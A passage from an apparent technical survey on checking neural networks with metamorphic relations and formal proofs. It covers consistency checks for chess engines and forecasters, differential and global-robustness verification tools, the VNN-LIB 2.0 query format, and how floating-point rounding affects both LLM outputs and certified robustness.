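| Rotate or mirror the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchange White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Leela fails this test one time in five or one time in a thousand, depending on the tolerance, so a violation rate means little without one. Large failures are rare but serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. The move was a blunder, and Leela's estimate fell to 0% after it was played.

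A violation here proves that at least one of the two ratings is wrong, but not which one. It also doesn't prove that the code has a fault, because Leela's network isn't mathematically constrained to treat rotated boards alike. The relation follows from the rules of chess, which the network had to learn.

When Fluri and colleagues used a search algorithm to look for bad positions, they found up to nine times as many failures as with random sampling. Only a proof covering all pairs of related inputs could rule out further failures.

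Forecasts raise the same difficulty, because the right answer doesn't exist yet. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used the laws of probability as relations. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone could bet against both at those odds and profit whoever wins. Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit that such a bettor could guarantee. For a probability p that an event happens and q that it doesn't, the measure is

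−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The measure is 0 if p and q add up to 1. For 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, the chosen threshold for a violation. For 89% and 1%, whose sum is also ten points away from 100%, it is 0.057. The measure gives more weight to errors near 0% or 100%, because a 1% chance is very different from an 11% chance.

They applied ten checks to a range of models, using questions from forecasting websites. The table shows six of the checks, with results for o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. The correlation column shows how strongly inconsistency on each check correlated with inaccurate forecasts across all the forecasters they analysed.

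| Check | Violations by o1-mini | Correlation with inaccuracy | Does always answering 50% pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | Yes |
| A reworded question gets the same probability | 56% | 0.57 | Yes |
| If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 0.51 | Yes |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 | Yes |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% | 0.20 | No |
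| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | No |

The correlations suggest that some checks could help rank forecasters years before anyone knows the outcomes, but the correlations varied between question sets. On a second set of questions, made from news articles, the correlation for the first check was −0.36, so more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The last check in the table still had a correlation of 0.71. Part of the link between consistency and accuracy exists because better models tend to have more of both.

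### Why consistent answers can all be wrong

A relation compares outputs only with one another, so it can't detect an error that they share. Suppose a program has its list of class names in the wrong order and labels every cat "dog". A photograph of a cat and a brightened copy both get the label "dog", so the program passes a test that requires the two labels to match. It will also pass every other test that requires the label to stay the same, as long as the class predicted by the underlying network doesn't change.

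Cho and colleagues measured how often a relation holds even though the answer is wrong. They used human labels to check whether the answer to each source question was right. In about 27% of tests, the answer was wrong but the relation held. The answer was wrong and the relation failed in another 10%, so the relations flagged only about 10 of every 37 wrong answers. They also failed in 11% of tests where the first answer was right. Some of these failures were real mistakes on the follow-up question, which the labels couldn't have revealed, and others were false alarms.

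A forecaster can be consistent without being informative. One that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues used. It fails the other three, including the two that tracked accuracy best on the questions from forecasting websites. Both of those checks involve conditional probabilities. Making a forecaster more consistent also doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues asked a small model several related questions at a time and adjusted its answers to make them more consistent. Consistency improved on the checks they had adjusted for, but the researchers saw no reliable improvement in accuracy or on the other checks.

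Testers can catch some of these cases with relations that require the output to change. *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster* includes one. The program should scale new data using the range of the training data. If the tester adds a large constant to the new data alone, the forecast should not simply shift by the same constant. If it does, the program is wrongly taking the range from the new data.

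*Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* applies the same idea to questions with numerical conditions. The first test adds a redundant sentence, so the answer must stay the same. The second reverses a comparison or scales a quantity, so the answer should normally change. A model that has memorised the original answer passes the first test and fails the second. But a model can also pass the second test by replacing one wrong answer with another, because the test only requires the answer to change.

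## Proving a relation for every pair of inputs

A metamorphic test checks a relation only on the pairs of inputs it runs. If the network is small enough, a verifier can prove that the relation holds for every pair in a region.

### Two runs as one network

The standard method is to copy the network, give x to the original and x′ to the copy, and treat the two as a single larger network with inputs (x, x′) and outputs (f(x), f(x′)). *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) calls this a product network. The engineer adds a condition that links the inputs, such as ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r, and a relation the outputs should satisfy. The verifier then searches for a pair of inputs that meets the condition but breaks the relation. If none exists, the relation holds for every pair that meets the condition. To compare two different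 networks, the engineer puts both into the product and gives them the same input.

A Lipschitz bound is a relation of this kind:

for every x, x′: ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖.

Tobler and colleagues also state their margin bounds as relations that hold for every pair of inputs, so multiplying the layer norms already proves such a relation. This takes little computation because it tracks only the difference between the network's two runs. For most other relations, the verifier must also track the activation values in each run, because those values determine which ReLUs are on.

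### Following the difference through the layers

Suppose compression changes one hidden weight of the example network from −1 to −0.9, which changes the second output from max(0, x₁ − x₂) to max(0, x₁ − 0.9x₂). If x₁ and x₂ both range over [−2, 2], how far apart can the old and new values of this output be on the same input?

If the verifier computes the two output ranges separately, it gets [0, 4] for the old network and [0, 3.8] for the new one. These ranges don't reflect that both networks receive the same input, so the verifier has to allow for one output being 4 while the other is 0, which gives a bound of 4 on the difference. If the verifier tracks the difference instead, the two weighted sums differ by 0.1x₂, which is at most 0.2. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.2. This bound is exact, because the input (2, −2) gives outputs of 4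 and 3.8.

Splitting the input set is a poor substitute. Separate ranges give a bound of 4 even when the second network is an exact copy of the first. Lowering that bound to 0.2 with a uniform grid requires cells with sides of 0.1, or 1,600 cells for only two inputs. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, used two existing verifiers to try to prove that a network equals itself. DeepPoly could not prove it in any amount of time, and ReluVal stopped without a proof after several hours. Their own tool, which tracks differences, proved it in less than a second.

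Subtracting the outputs at the end can give too loose a bound on their difference, even if the verifier keeps each output as a function of the shared input. Each time the verifier encloses an unstable ReLU between two lines, it adds an error term, and the two copies of the network get separate error terms that can't cancel. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) shows this on a network with the same hidden weights as our example. With inputs in [0, 1], the unstable ReLU adds an error of up to 0.5 in each copy, so the final subtraction bounds the difference only to [−1, 1]. The true difference is 0, and the verifier finds this if it carries the difference through every layer.

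Two rules are enough to do this. For a weight that changes from w to w′ while its input changes from y to y′,

w′y′ − wy = w′(y′ − y) + (w′ − w)y.

The first term scales the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds what the changed weight contributes. The rule for ReLUs depends on whether each of the two neurons is on, off or unstable, which makes nine cases. The difference passes through unchanged if both are on and becomes 0 if both are off. If both are unstable, it can shrink but can't grow or change sign.

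A footnote in the ReluDiff paper matters to anyone implementing the method, because it gives a tighter limit than the printed rule. When both neurons are unstable and the difference could have either sign, the printed rule uses the second neuron's own upper limit, which would be 3.8 in our example. The footnote's limit would be 0.2, but Paulsen and colleagues had not yet proved it when they submitted the paper.

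### Is the compressed network equivalent?

Paulsen and colleagues compressed 49 networks by cutting each weight from 32 bits to 16. They then tried to prove that compression never changed one chosen score by more than 0.05 for ACAS Xu, 1 for the digit classifiers and 0.25 for a network that recognises a person's activity from phone sensors. Each problem had a 30-minute limit.

| Networks and inputs | ReLUs | Problems | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
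|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, boxes from safety properties | 300 | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| Digits, every pixel ±3 grey levels | 300 | 100 | 100 | 47 | 34 |
| Digits, every pixel ±3 grey levels | 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits, every pixel ±3 grey levels | 4,096 | 100 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits, three pixels free | 300 to 4,096 | 300 | 300 | 297 | 280 |
| Activity recognition, every input ±0.1 | 500 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

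ReluDiff proved 745 of the 842 properties, and neither of the other tools proved more than 413. For one ACAS Xu property, it checked about 66,000 sub-boxes, while ReluVal needed more than 66 million. Each image or activity proof covers only inputs near one test input.

Two networks can have nearly equal scores and still give different classes. On the input (−1.9, −2), the original example network outputs (0, 0.1), which is class 2, while the changed network outputs (0, 0), which the tie rule assigns to class 1. An engineer who cares about the class has to prove that the two networks always give the same class, a property called Top-1 equivalence.

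In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) proved that deciding Top-1 equivalence is as hard as the standard verification problem for ReLU networks. They also found that tracking differences doesn't help in deciding Top-1 equivalence. In our example, the margin can change by up to 0.2, so the bound can't rule out a change of class on inputs whose original margin is below 0.2, and Top-1 equivalence must hold on all of those inputs too.

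They solve this by requiring agreement only where the original network is confident. Classifiers commonly turn scores into confidences with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If the top class has a confidence of at least δ, its margin over every other class is at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is just over 0.2 for δ = 55%. The changed example network therefore gives the same class as the original on every input in the box where the original is at least 55% confident. This guarantee does not cover (−1.9, −2), where the original's confidence was only 52.5%.

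Their tool, VeryDiff, stores the difference as a linear function of the inputs plus error terms, whereas ReluDiff often uses a plain range. After the unstable ReLU in our example, VeryDiff would store the difference as 0.05x₂ ± 0.1, which is again at most 0.2 in size. In their tests on pruned particle classifiers for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff's median speed was more than 300 times that of α,β-CROWN. For equivalence with a confidence threshold, it certified more than four times as many properties. VeryDiff can now also compare a network with a copy whose activation functions have been replaced by polynomials, which allow computation on encrypted data.

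An equivalence proof can also save an engineer from having to verify a network again after changing it. The original example network has a margin of at least 1 for all x₁ in [0, 2] and x₂ in [1, 3]. The changed weight moves the second score by at most 0.3 for these inputs, so the new network has a margin of at least 0.7.

But the compressed network also repeats the original's mistakes. One ACAS Xu network violated property 8 because it had learned advice that differed from the lookup table. A Top-1 equivalent copy would give the same wrong advice, and the equivalence proof would still be correct.

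### Monotonicity

To prove that a score never falls when x₁ rises, the verifier gives both copies the same x₂ and raises x₁ by some d ≥ 0 in the second. In the example network, both hidden sums rise by d. ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so neither score can fall, for any starting input. Computing separate output ranges for x and x′ could not prove this, even with endless splitting, because x and x′ can be arbitrarily close, and their output ranges then overlap.

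The first score minus the second is harder to verify. Each ReLU output can rise by anything from 0 to d, so the change in their difference lies in [−d, d], and the verifier has to split on the ReLU states. It finds a counterexample in the case where only the second ReLU is on. Moving from (1, −2) to (1.5, −2) changes the scores from (0, 3) to (0, 3.5), so the first score minus the second falls from −3 to −3.5.

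### Robustness for all confident inputs

Inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary get different classes no matter how close they are, so a global relation about classes has to exempt inputs near the boundary.

The 2024 paper by Athavale and colleagues uses a confidence threshold τ to decide which pairs are exempt. For every x and x′ within r of each other, if the network's confidence at x is above τ, then x′ must get the same class as x. The example network gives (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05) different classes, but its confidence at each is only 52.5%, so any higher threshold exempts the pair.

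A Lipschitz constant can prove this property directly. The example network's margin changes by at most 2 per unit of Euclidean distance, so for r = 0.5 it changes by at most 1, and a margin above 1 can't change sign. With two classes, a margin of 1 corresponds to a confidence of 73.1%, so the network is globally robust above that threshold.

For larger radii or lower thresholds, the condition may be stricter than users need. A network might label a photograph a dog with 95% confidence, then label it a cat with 60% confidence after a small change. This is harmless if the system sends every answer below 80% confidence to a person. The 2026 paper therefore adds a symmetric version, which requires two nearby inputs to get the same class only if the network is confident about both. In our example, two inputs of different classes with margins above 0.5 would need margins more than 1 apart, which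 is impossible within a distance of 0.5, so the threshold falls from 73.1% to 62.2%.

The 2024 method used a product network and an existing verifier, Marabou. The networks it was tested on had up to 50 neurons, and according to the later paper, at most 15 of these were ReLUs. Three of the four networks were robust at every confidence threshold above 50%. The fourth, which assessed credit risk, had counterexamples at thresholds below 70% but was robust above 75%.

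TwoSafe, the tool from the 2026 paper, adapts VeryDiff to handle two different inputs. The difficulty is letting the inputs differ without losing the link between them. For an input in [0, 1] and a radius of 0.1, TwoSafe represents each copy as a shared value between 0.05 and 0.95 plus its own offset between -0.05 and 0.05. This covers exactly the pairs in [0, 1] that differ by at most 0.1.

It also makes splitting safe. TwoSafe cuts the range of the shared value or of an offset, and the resulting parts overlap slightly, so no pair is lost. If a verifier instead cut [0, 1] at 0.5 and checked both copies in the same half, it would miss the pair (0.49, 0.51) and might declare a fragile network robust.

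The table shows the lowest confidence threshold that TwoSafe could prove within two hours and how long the proof took. The radius applies to each input after scaling.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Radius | Confident about one input | Confident about both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 60% (1.5 s) | 60% (2 s) |
| Particle classifier | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 90% (0.7 s) | 80% (58 s) |
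| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 70% (1.9 h) | 60% (1.9 h) |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 60% (1.4 s) | 60% (11 s) |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 99% (2.5 s) | 90% (11 s) |

The older method verified only the bar exam network. It ran out of time or memory on the others, or returned false counterexamples because its approximation of softmax was too coarse.

The guarantees are narrower than the word "global" suggests. For activity recognition, each input ranges from −1 to 1, so a radius of 0.001 is only 0.05% of the range. That network was also trained with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier. The ACAS Xu proof covers one box, in which three of the five scaled inputs vary by at most 0.08. A 99% threshold exempts every input on which the network is less than 99% confident, so the engineer should measure how many real inputs remain.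 The guarantees also don't rule out a network being confidently wrong on both inputs in a pair.

### Fairness

Fairness proofs use the same encoding with a different link between the inputs. The two inputs describe people who differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and match in everything else up to a small tolerance. If the network classifies one of them with high confidence, it must give the other the same class.

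Athavale and colleagues proved in about 10 seconds that the credit network satisfies this for gender, and separately for age, above a threshold of 50%. For a network trained on the COMPAS data, which record whether criminal defendants reoffend, they found counterexamples for gender at every threshold they tried. For ethnicity, they still found counterexamples at 99%. They got a proof only at 99.9%, and it took almost three hours. That proof doesn't cover anyone for whom the network's confidence is 99.9% or less, and the network's overall accuracy was only 74%.

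Even without a threshold, this is a limited kind of fairness. The relation compares inputs that differ in the sensitive attribute and are nearly identical otherwise, so a network can satisfy it and still treat groups differently through another input, such as a postcode that correlates with ethnicity.

### Relations across many runs

Some properties involve more than two runs. Suppose an attacker must choose one perturbation and add it to every input. In the example network, the input (1, 0.5) is class 1 and the input (1, −0.5) is class 2, and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.6. Either input can change class when checked separately, but the first changes only if x₂ falls by more than 0.5, and the second only if x₂ rises by at least 0.5. No single perturbation can do both, so at least one input always keeps its class.

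A verifier can miss this if it doesn't keep track of the shared perturbation. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) describes one earlier method that ignores the links between runs, and another that approximates each run separately and adds the links only at the input layer. The paper's own tool, RACoon, uses the links to tighten the bounds across runs, then passes the result to a mixed-integer optimiser. A related input-relational method by Banerjee and others also works on several runs of one network, so it can't compare a network with its compressed version, as Teuber and colleagues point out.

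### Writing the relation in VNN-LIB 2.0

VNN-LIB is the standard language for giving a property to a verifier, and the network usually comes in a separate ONNX file. Version 1.0 allowed only one network with one input and one output, so to verify a relation, users first had to merge copies of the network into a single ONNX file. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that the merged file doesn't identify the copies as the same network, so the verifier can't share bounds between them, and that the merged file isn't the one people deploy.

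Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks. This is the core of a query about whether the example network's first score can fall when x₁ rises:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [2]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
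```

The assertions describe a counterexample, so the score is monotonic if the verifier finds that they can't all be true. A full query also includes the VNN-LIB version and normally limits the inputs to a box. The `equal-to` line requires both names to refer to the same model file. For a network and its compressed version, the user writes `isomorphic-to` instead, which means the networks have the same structure but possibly different weights. Either line lets the verifier reuse results from one network when it analyses the other. The type `real` lets the verifier ignore rounding.

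Users can also refer to values in hidden layers. The language has no exponential function, so users have to write a confidence threshold as a margin between scores or use a network that outputs confidences.

Adoption has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version 2.0 specification. The tools could parse most of these specifications and fell back to version 1.0 when they couldn't. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

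### Proofs compared with sampled pairs

The rarer a violation is, the more likely random tests are to miss it. The original and changed example networks disagree about the class on 1.25% of the box from −2 to 2, and 300 random inputs would all miss this region about 2% of the time. If compression had changed the weight only to −0.999, the region would be a hundred times smaller, and 300 tests would miss it 96% of the time. A verifier that searches the ReLU states can find the region no matter how thin it is.

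If 300 random tests all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of inputs violate the relation. This applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests, and an attacker can choose others. TwoSafe's proof for the activity network included the confidence threshold, covered every pair within the radius across 561 inputs, and took 1.4 seconds.

Most networks are harder to verify. A product network has twice as many inputs as the original. For ACAS Xu, this raises the number of equal cells of radius 0.1 from 3,125 to almost 10 million. Tracking differences avoids much of this extra work, but ReluDiff failed on 78 of the 100 hardest problems for a network with 4,096 ReLUs. Testing also works on chess engines and language models, which are far too large for these proofs.

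Testing and proof also work well together. When ReluDiff's bound is too weak to prove the property, it tests a fixed number of sample inputs and splits the region only if none of them violates the property. An engineer can follow the same order for whole relations, testing each one first and attempting a proof only if it passes.

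## Rounding and the order of operations in the deployed network

The certificates and relation proofs described so far hold for the real-number network. The deployed network rounds after almost every operation, and its outputs depend on details that the weights don't determine, such as the order in which a processor adds the terms of a sum.

### One sum with two answers

Single precision, also called float32, is the default number format of the main machine learning libraries. It keeps 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate the consequence with the sum

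2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

The exact value of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1. In float32, 2²⁴ + 1 is halfway between two representable numbers and the processor rounds it to 2²⁴, so subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0. Computing 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 instead gives 1. Double precision (float64), which keeps 53 binary digits, gives 1 in either order. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in language models, keeps only 8 binary digits, so even 256 + 1 − 256 gives 0.

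A weighted sum in a layer can have thousands of terms, which processors split into groups and add in parallel. The grouping depends on the hardware, the library and the number of inputs processed at once.

Rounding can also break a relation that holds for the real-number function. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a float32 counterexample in which SoftSign returns 0.9375 for 15 but about 0.93749994 for 15.00000286. The denominator should increase by the same amount as x, but rounding makes it increase by more.

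### Why language models give different answers to the same prompt

Under greedy decoding, a language model always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should always give the same text. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested this on 12 set-ups, one for each combination of GPU type (two types), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32 prompts). The table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, of accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition across the 12 set-ups.

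| Model | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before answering. At some point two tokens have almost equal probabilities. In one example, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Once the choice of token changes, the rest of the text can change too. The effect on accuracy is large partly because the test has only 30 questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the first model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in bfloat16 and still 0.12 points in float32.

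Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, disputes this. The company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. But when it multiplied one row alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the results for that row differed. GPU programs split sums differently depending on the batch size, which on a shared server depends on how many other requests arrive at the same time. Yuan and colleagues changed the batch size and the hardware between runs, so their results fit this explanation.

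Thinking Machines then changed the GPU programs so that they add the terms of each sum in the same order whatever the batch size. Before the change, 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts. Afterwards, all 1,000 texts were identical.

In metamorphic testing, two runs can therefore disagree even if the follow-up input is an exact copy of the source input. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that the outputs of image generators also depend on the batch, and that nobody has evaluated an equivalent fix for these models.

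### Bounds on the real-number network and on the deployed one

Verifiers also compute in floating point, and many are designed so that their own rounding can't make a bound too narrow. Interval arithmetic does this by rounding every lower end down and every upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact answer. Szász and colleagues call such a verifier theoretically sound, but practically sound only if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce. If the order of additions can vary between runs, one input can have several possible outputs, and the bounds must contain them all.

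A sum of four terms shows that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. The exact answer is 2, and both columns use float32:

| Order of additions | Program's output | Interval computed in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ | 2 | [2, 2] |
| 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴ | 0 | [0, 4] |

A verifier that uses the first order computes the interval [2, 2], which contains the exact answer, 2, but not the 0 that a program using the second order outputs. A verifier that computes in double precision gets [2, 2] in both orders, so its interval does not contain 0 even if it follows the program's order.

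Szász and colleagues proved conditions under which interval bounds cover the deployed network. If the network always adds terms in the same order, the verifier must use that order, with the same number format and rounding rule. If the order can vary, the verifier can get a valid lower bound from the order that gives the smallest result and a valid upper bound from the order that gives the largest. Sorting the terms by size doesn't always find those orders, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding them is NP-hard in general. Bounds from CROWN and similar methods may also fail to cover the deployed network, because these methods evaluate their linear formulas with ordinary interval sums.

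Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including versions of β-CROWN and DeepPoly, and found that none was practically sound in general. Every configuration missed possible outputs when the deployed network used a different precision from the one the verifier assumed, and also on the hardest test of the order of operations. Some passed easier ordering tests, but the team attributes this to luck.

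The finding refutes a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often certificates fail in practice. The researchers designed the test networks to expose the problem, and the order of operations that matters in the hardest test did not occur in any of the eight environments they tested. The precision result is more immediately concerning, because most of the configurations computed in 64 bits and most networks run in 32 or fewer.

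### False certificates at very small radii

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found false certificates from a complete verifier. They looked for images that the verifier only just certified, where a tiny rounding error could change the class. They also compared five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch and found that each rounded differently, so a certificate can be true for one implementation and false for another.

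Rounding can also invalidate the margin check's result, even though the check usually underestimates the robust radius and so has some slack. On the input (1, −10⁻⁷), the example network's exact scores are 1 − 10⁻⁷ and 1 + 10⁻⁷, so it reports class 2 with a margin of 2 × 10⁻⁷. The margin's Lipschitz constant is 2, and the check certifies a radius of 9.5 × 10⁻⁸. The input (1, −10⁻⁸) lies within that radius, but float32 rounds both of its exact scores, 1 − 10⁻⁸ and 1 + 10⁻⁸, to 1, and the tie rule assigns the input to class 1.

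Murray searched for such cases in three ordinarily trained image classifiers, using certificates from the formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues. That certifier calculates with exact fractions, so any error had to come from the network's own rounding. He found false certificates for all three networks and stopped at 30 for each. Their radii depended on the number format:

| Format of the deployed network | Radii of the false certificates |
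|---|---|
| float16 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| float32 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float64 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Murray searched around every certified test image, at the standard radii for these networks (0.141 to 0.3), for another image that the float32 network classified differently, and found none. The search could have missed some, but rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most test images pass the check by a wide margin. However, someone who can alter the weights can produce false certificates for ordinary test images at the same radii. The real-number check doesn't account for the network's rounding, so it can't be used to distinguish these false certificates from sound ones.

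### Adding rounding to the margin check

The obvious repair would be to find a Lipschitz constant for the deployed network, but rounding makes this useless. Consider a program that adds 1 to its input. In float32 it outputs exactly 1 for the input 2⁻²⁴. The next representable input is only 2⁻⁴⁷ larger, but the output jumps to 1 + 2⁻²³. The output has risen almost 17 million times as much as the input, though the real-number function has a slope of 1. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close together the inputs are, so no constant K works in general. (Float32 has finitely many numbers, so a largest ratio does exist, but it would be far too large to certify anything.)

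Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network and separately bounds how far the deployed network can differ from that network. Rounding to nearest changes a float32 result by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴ of its size, about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For a weighted sum of n products, the errors add up to at most about nu times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of the additions. For example, summing 1, 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ takes three additions, and the absolute values total about 2²⁵, so the bound allows an error of about 6. That range includes both the correct answer, 2, and the wrong answer, 0.

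The method goes through the network one layer at a time:

1. Bound the length of each layer's input over the whole ball. The first bound is R₀ = ‖x‖ + r. Each later one is R_ℓ = ‖W_ℓ‖ × R_{ℓ−1} + ‖b_ℓ‖.
2. Check that no number in the layer can exceed the largest one that the format can hold.
3. Bound the deviation D_ℓ between the deployed layer's output and the exact one. It starts at D₀ = 0, because both networks receive the same input. The layer can amplify the existing deviation by slightly more than ‖W_ℓ‖, and it adds new rounding error of about (n + 1)u × ‖|W_ℓ|‖ × R_{ℓ−1}. Here n is the number of inputs to the layer, and |W_ℓ| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed.
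4. At the last layer, convert the deviation into a bound E on the error in the margin.

The formula uses the absolute values of the weights because weights of opposite sign can cancel in the exact sum, while their rounding errors do not. The full formula also includes small terms for the bias and for numbers close to zero.

Rounding enters the margin check twice. The engineer observes the deployed margin m̂(x) at the certified input, which may differ from the exact margin m(x) by up to E_centre. Every other input x′ in the ball has its own rounding error, of up to E_ball. This gives

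m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball ≥ m(x) − Kr − E_ball ≥ m̂(x) − E_centre − Kr − E_ball.

If the last expression is positive for every competing class, the deployed network gives the same class to every representable input in the ball.

For the example network at (1, −10⁻⁷), the two error bounds add up to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. The margin is far smaller, so the check no longer certifies any radius. At (1, 2) the margin is 3, and allowing for rounding reduces the certified radius of 1.5 by less than 0.000003.

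The theory assumes that the processor rounds each operation to the nearest representable number and that the activation function adds no rounding of its own. The second assumption holds for ReLU and the absolute value but not for tanh or the logistic function. Murray does not cover fused hardware operations or the special arithmetic of some accelerators, so an engineer has to confirm that the deployed program fits these assumptions.

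### The cost in certified inputs

The new check is stricter than the old one, so it certifies fewer inputs. Some of these certifications are lost because the worst-case bounds are much larger than the actual errors. Before deployment, an engineer can also run each input in float64, where rounding is negligible, and measure how far the float32 values differ. This measured difference replaces the worst-case deviation at the centre of the ball. The same run also gives the actual size of the layer outputs, which allows a smaller error bound for the rest of the ball.

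Murray tested six networks with ReLUs and fully connected layers, all trained to pass the margin check. The figures are verified robust accuracy in float32:

| Task | Radius | Real-number check | With rounding | With rounding and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST, clothing | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, colour photographs | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
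| HIGGS, particle physics | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 kinds of character | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 kinds of character | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

CIFAR-10 is the only task with a large loss. Its network has the same architecture as the one for 62 kinds of character, which lost less than a point, but its inputs differ. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, whereas the term Kr grows with the radius. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so its input vector is much longer than that of a typical character image, and the radius is smaller. The ratio of input length to radius is 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for the character task. As a result, the average allowance for rounding on CIFAR-10 was slightly larger than the average allowance for the perturbation.

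Width matters less. On the particle-physics task, widening the layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons increased the reduction in the share of inputs certified from 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points, and using measurements recovered about four-fifths of that reduction.

The new check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. Allowing for rounding lost no certificates in float64, but in float16 the check certified nothing. Its bounds become useless once the product nu reaches 1, which happens at 2,048 inputs to a layer in float16 and, by the same formula, at 256 in bfloat16. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which would allow much smaller bounds. Murray leaves that case to future work.

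### Comparison with ERAN

Murray compared his results with those of ERAN, the only other public verifier he knew of that accounts for the network's rounding at this scale. ERAN's DeepPoly method propagates linear bounds, much as CROWN does. The table again gives verified robust accuracy. Murray's float32 figures include measurements.

| Task | Murray, real numbers | Murray, float32 | ERAN, real numbers | ERAN, float32 |
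|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 kinds | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 kinds | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

On CIFAR-10, ERAN's more precise analysis certifies more images than Murray's method in real arithmetic, but almost none once it accounts for rounding. ERAN adds an error term for each product in its analysis, and these terms grow from layer to layer. Murray's method adds a single allowance for rounding to the final margin. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU.

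The comparison favours ERAN in two ways. ERAN had to certify only an L∞ box that fits inside Murray's Euclidean ball, and Murray modified ERAN to account for less rounding than a sound float32 analysis would. ERAN's unmodified float32 mode certified at most 0.02% of images on every task except MNIST. But the choice of networks favours Murray's method, because training had kept their Lipschitz bounds small.

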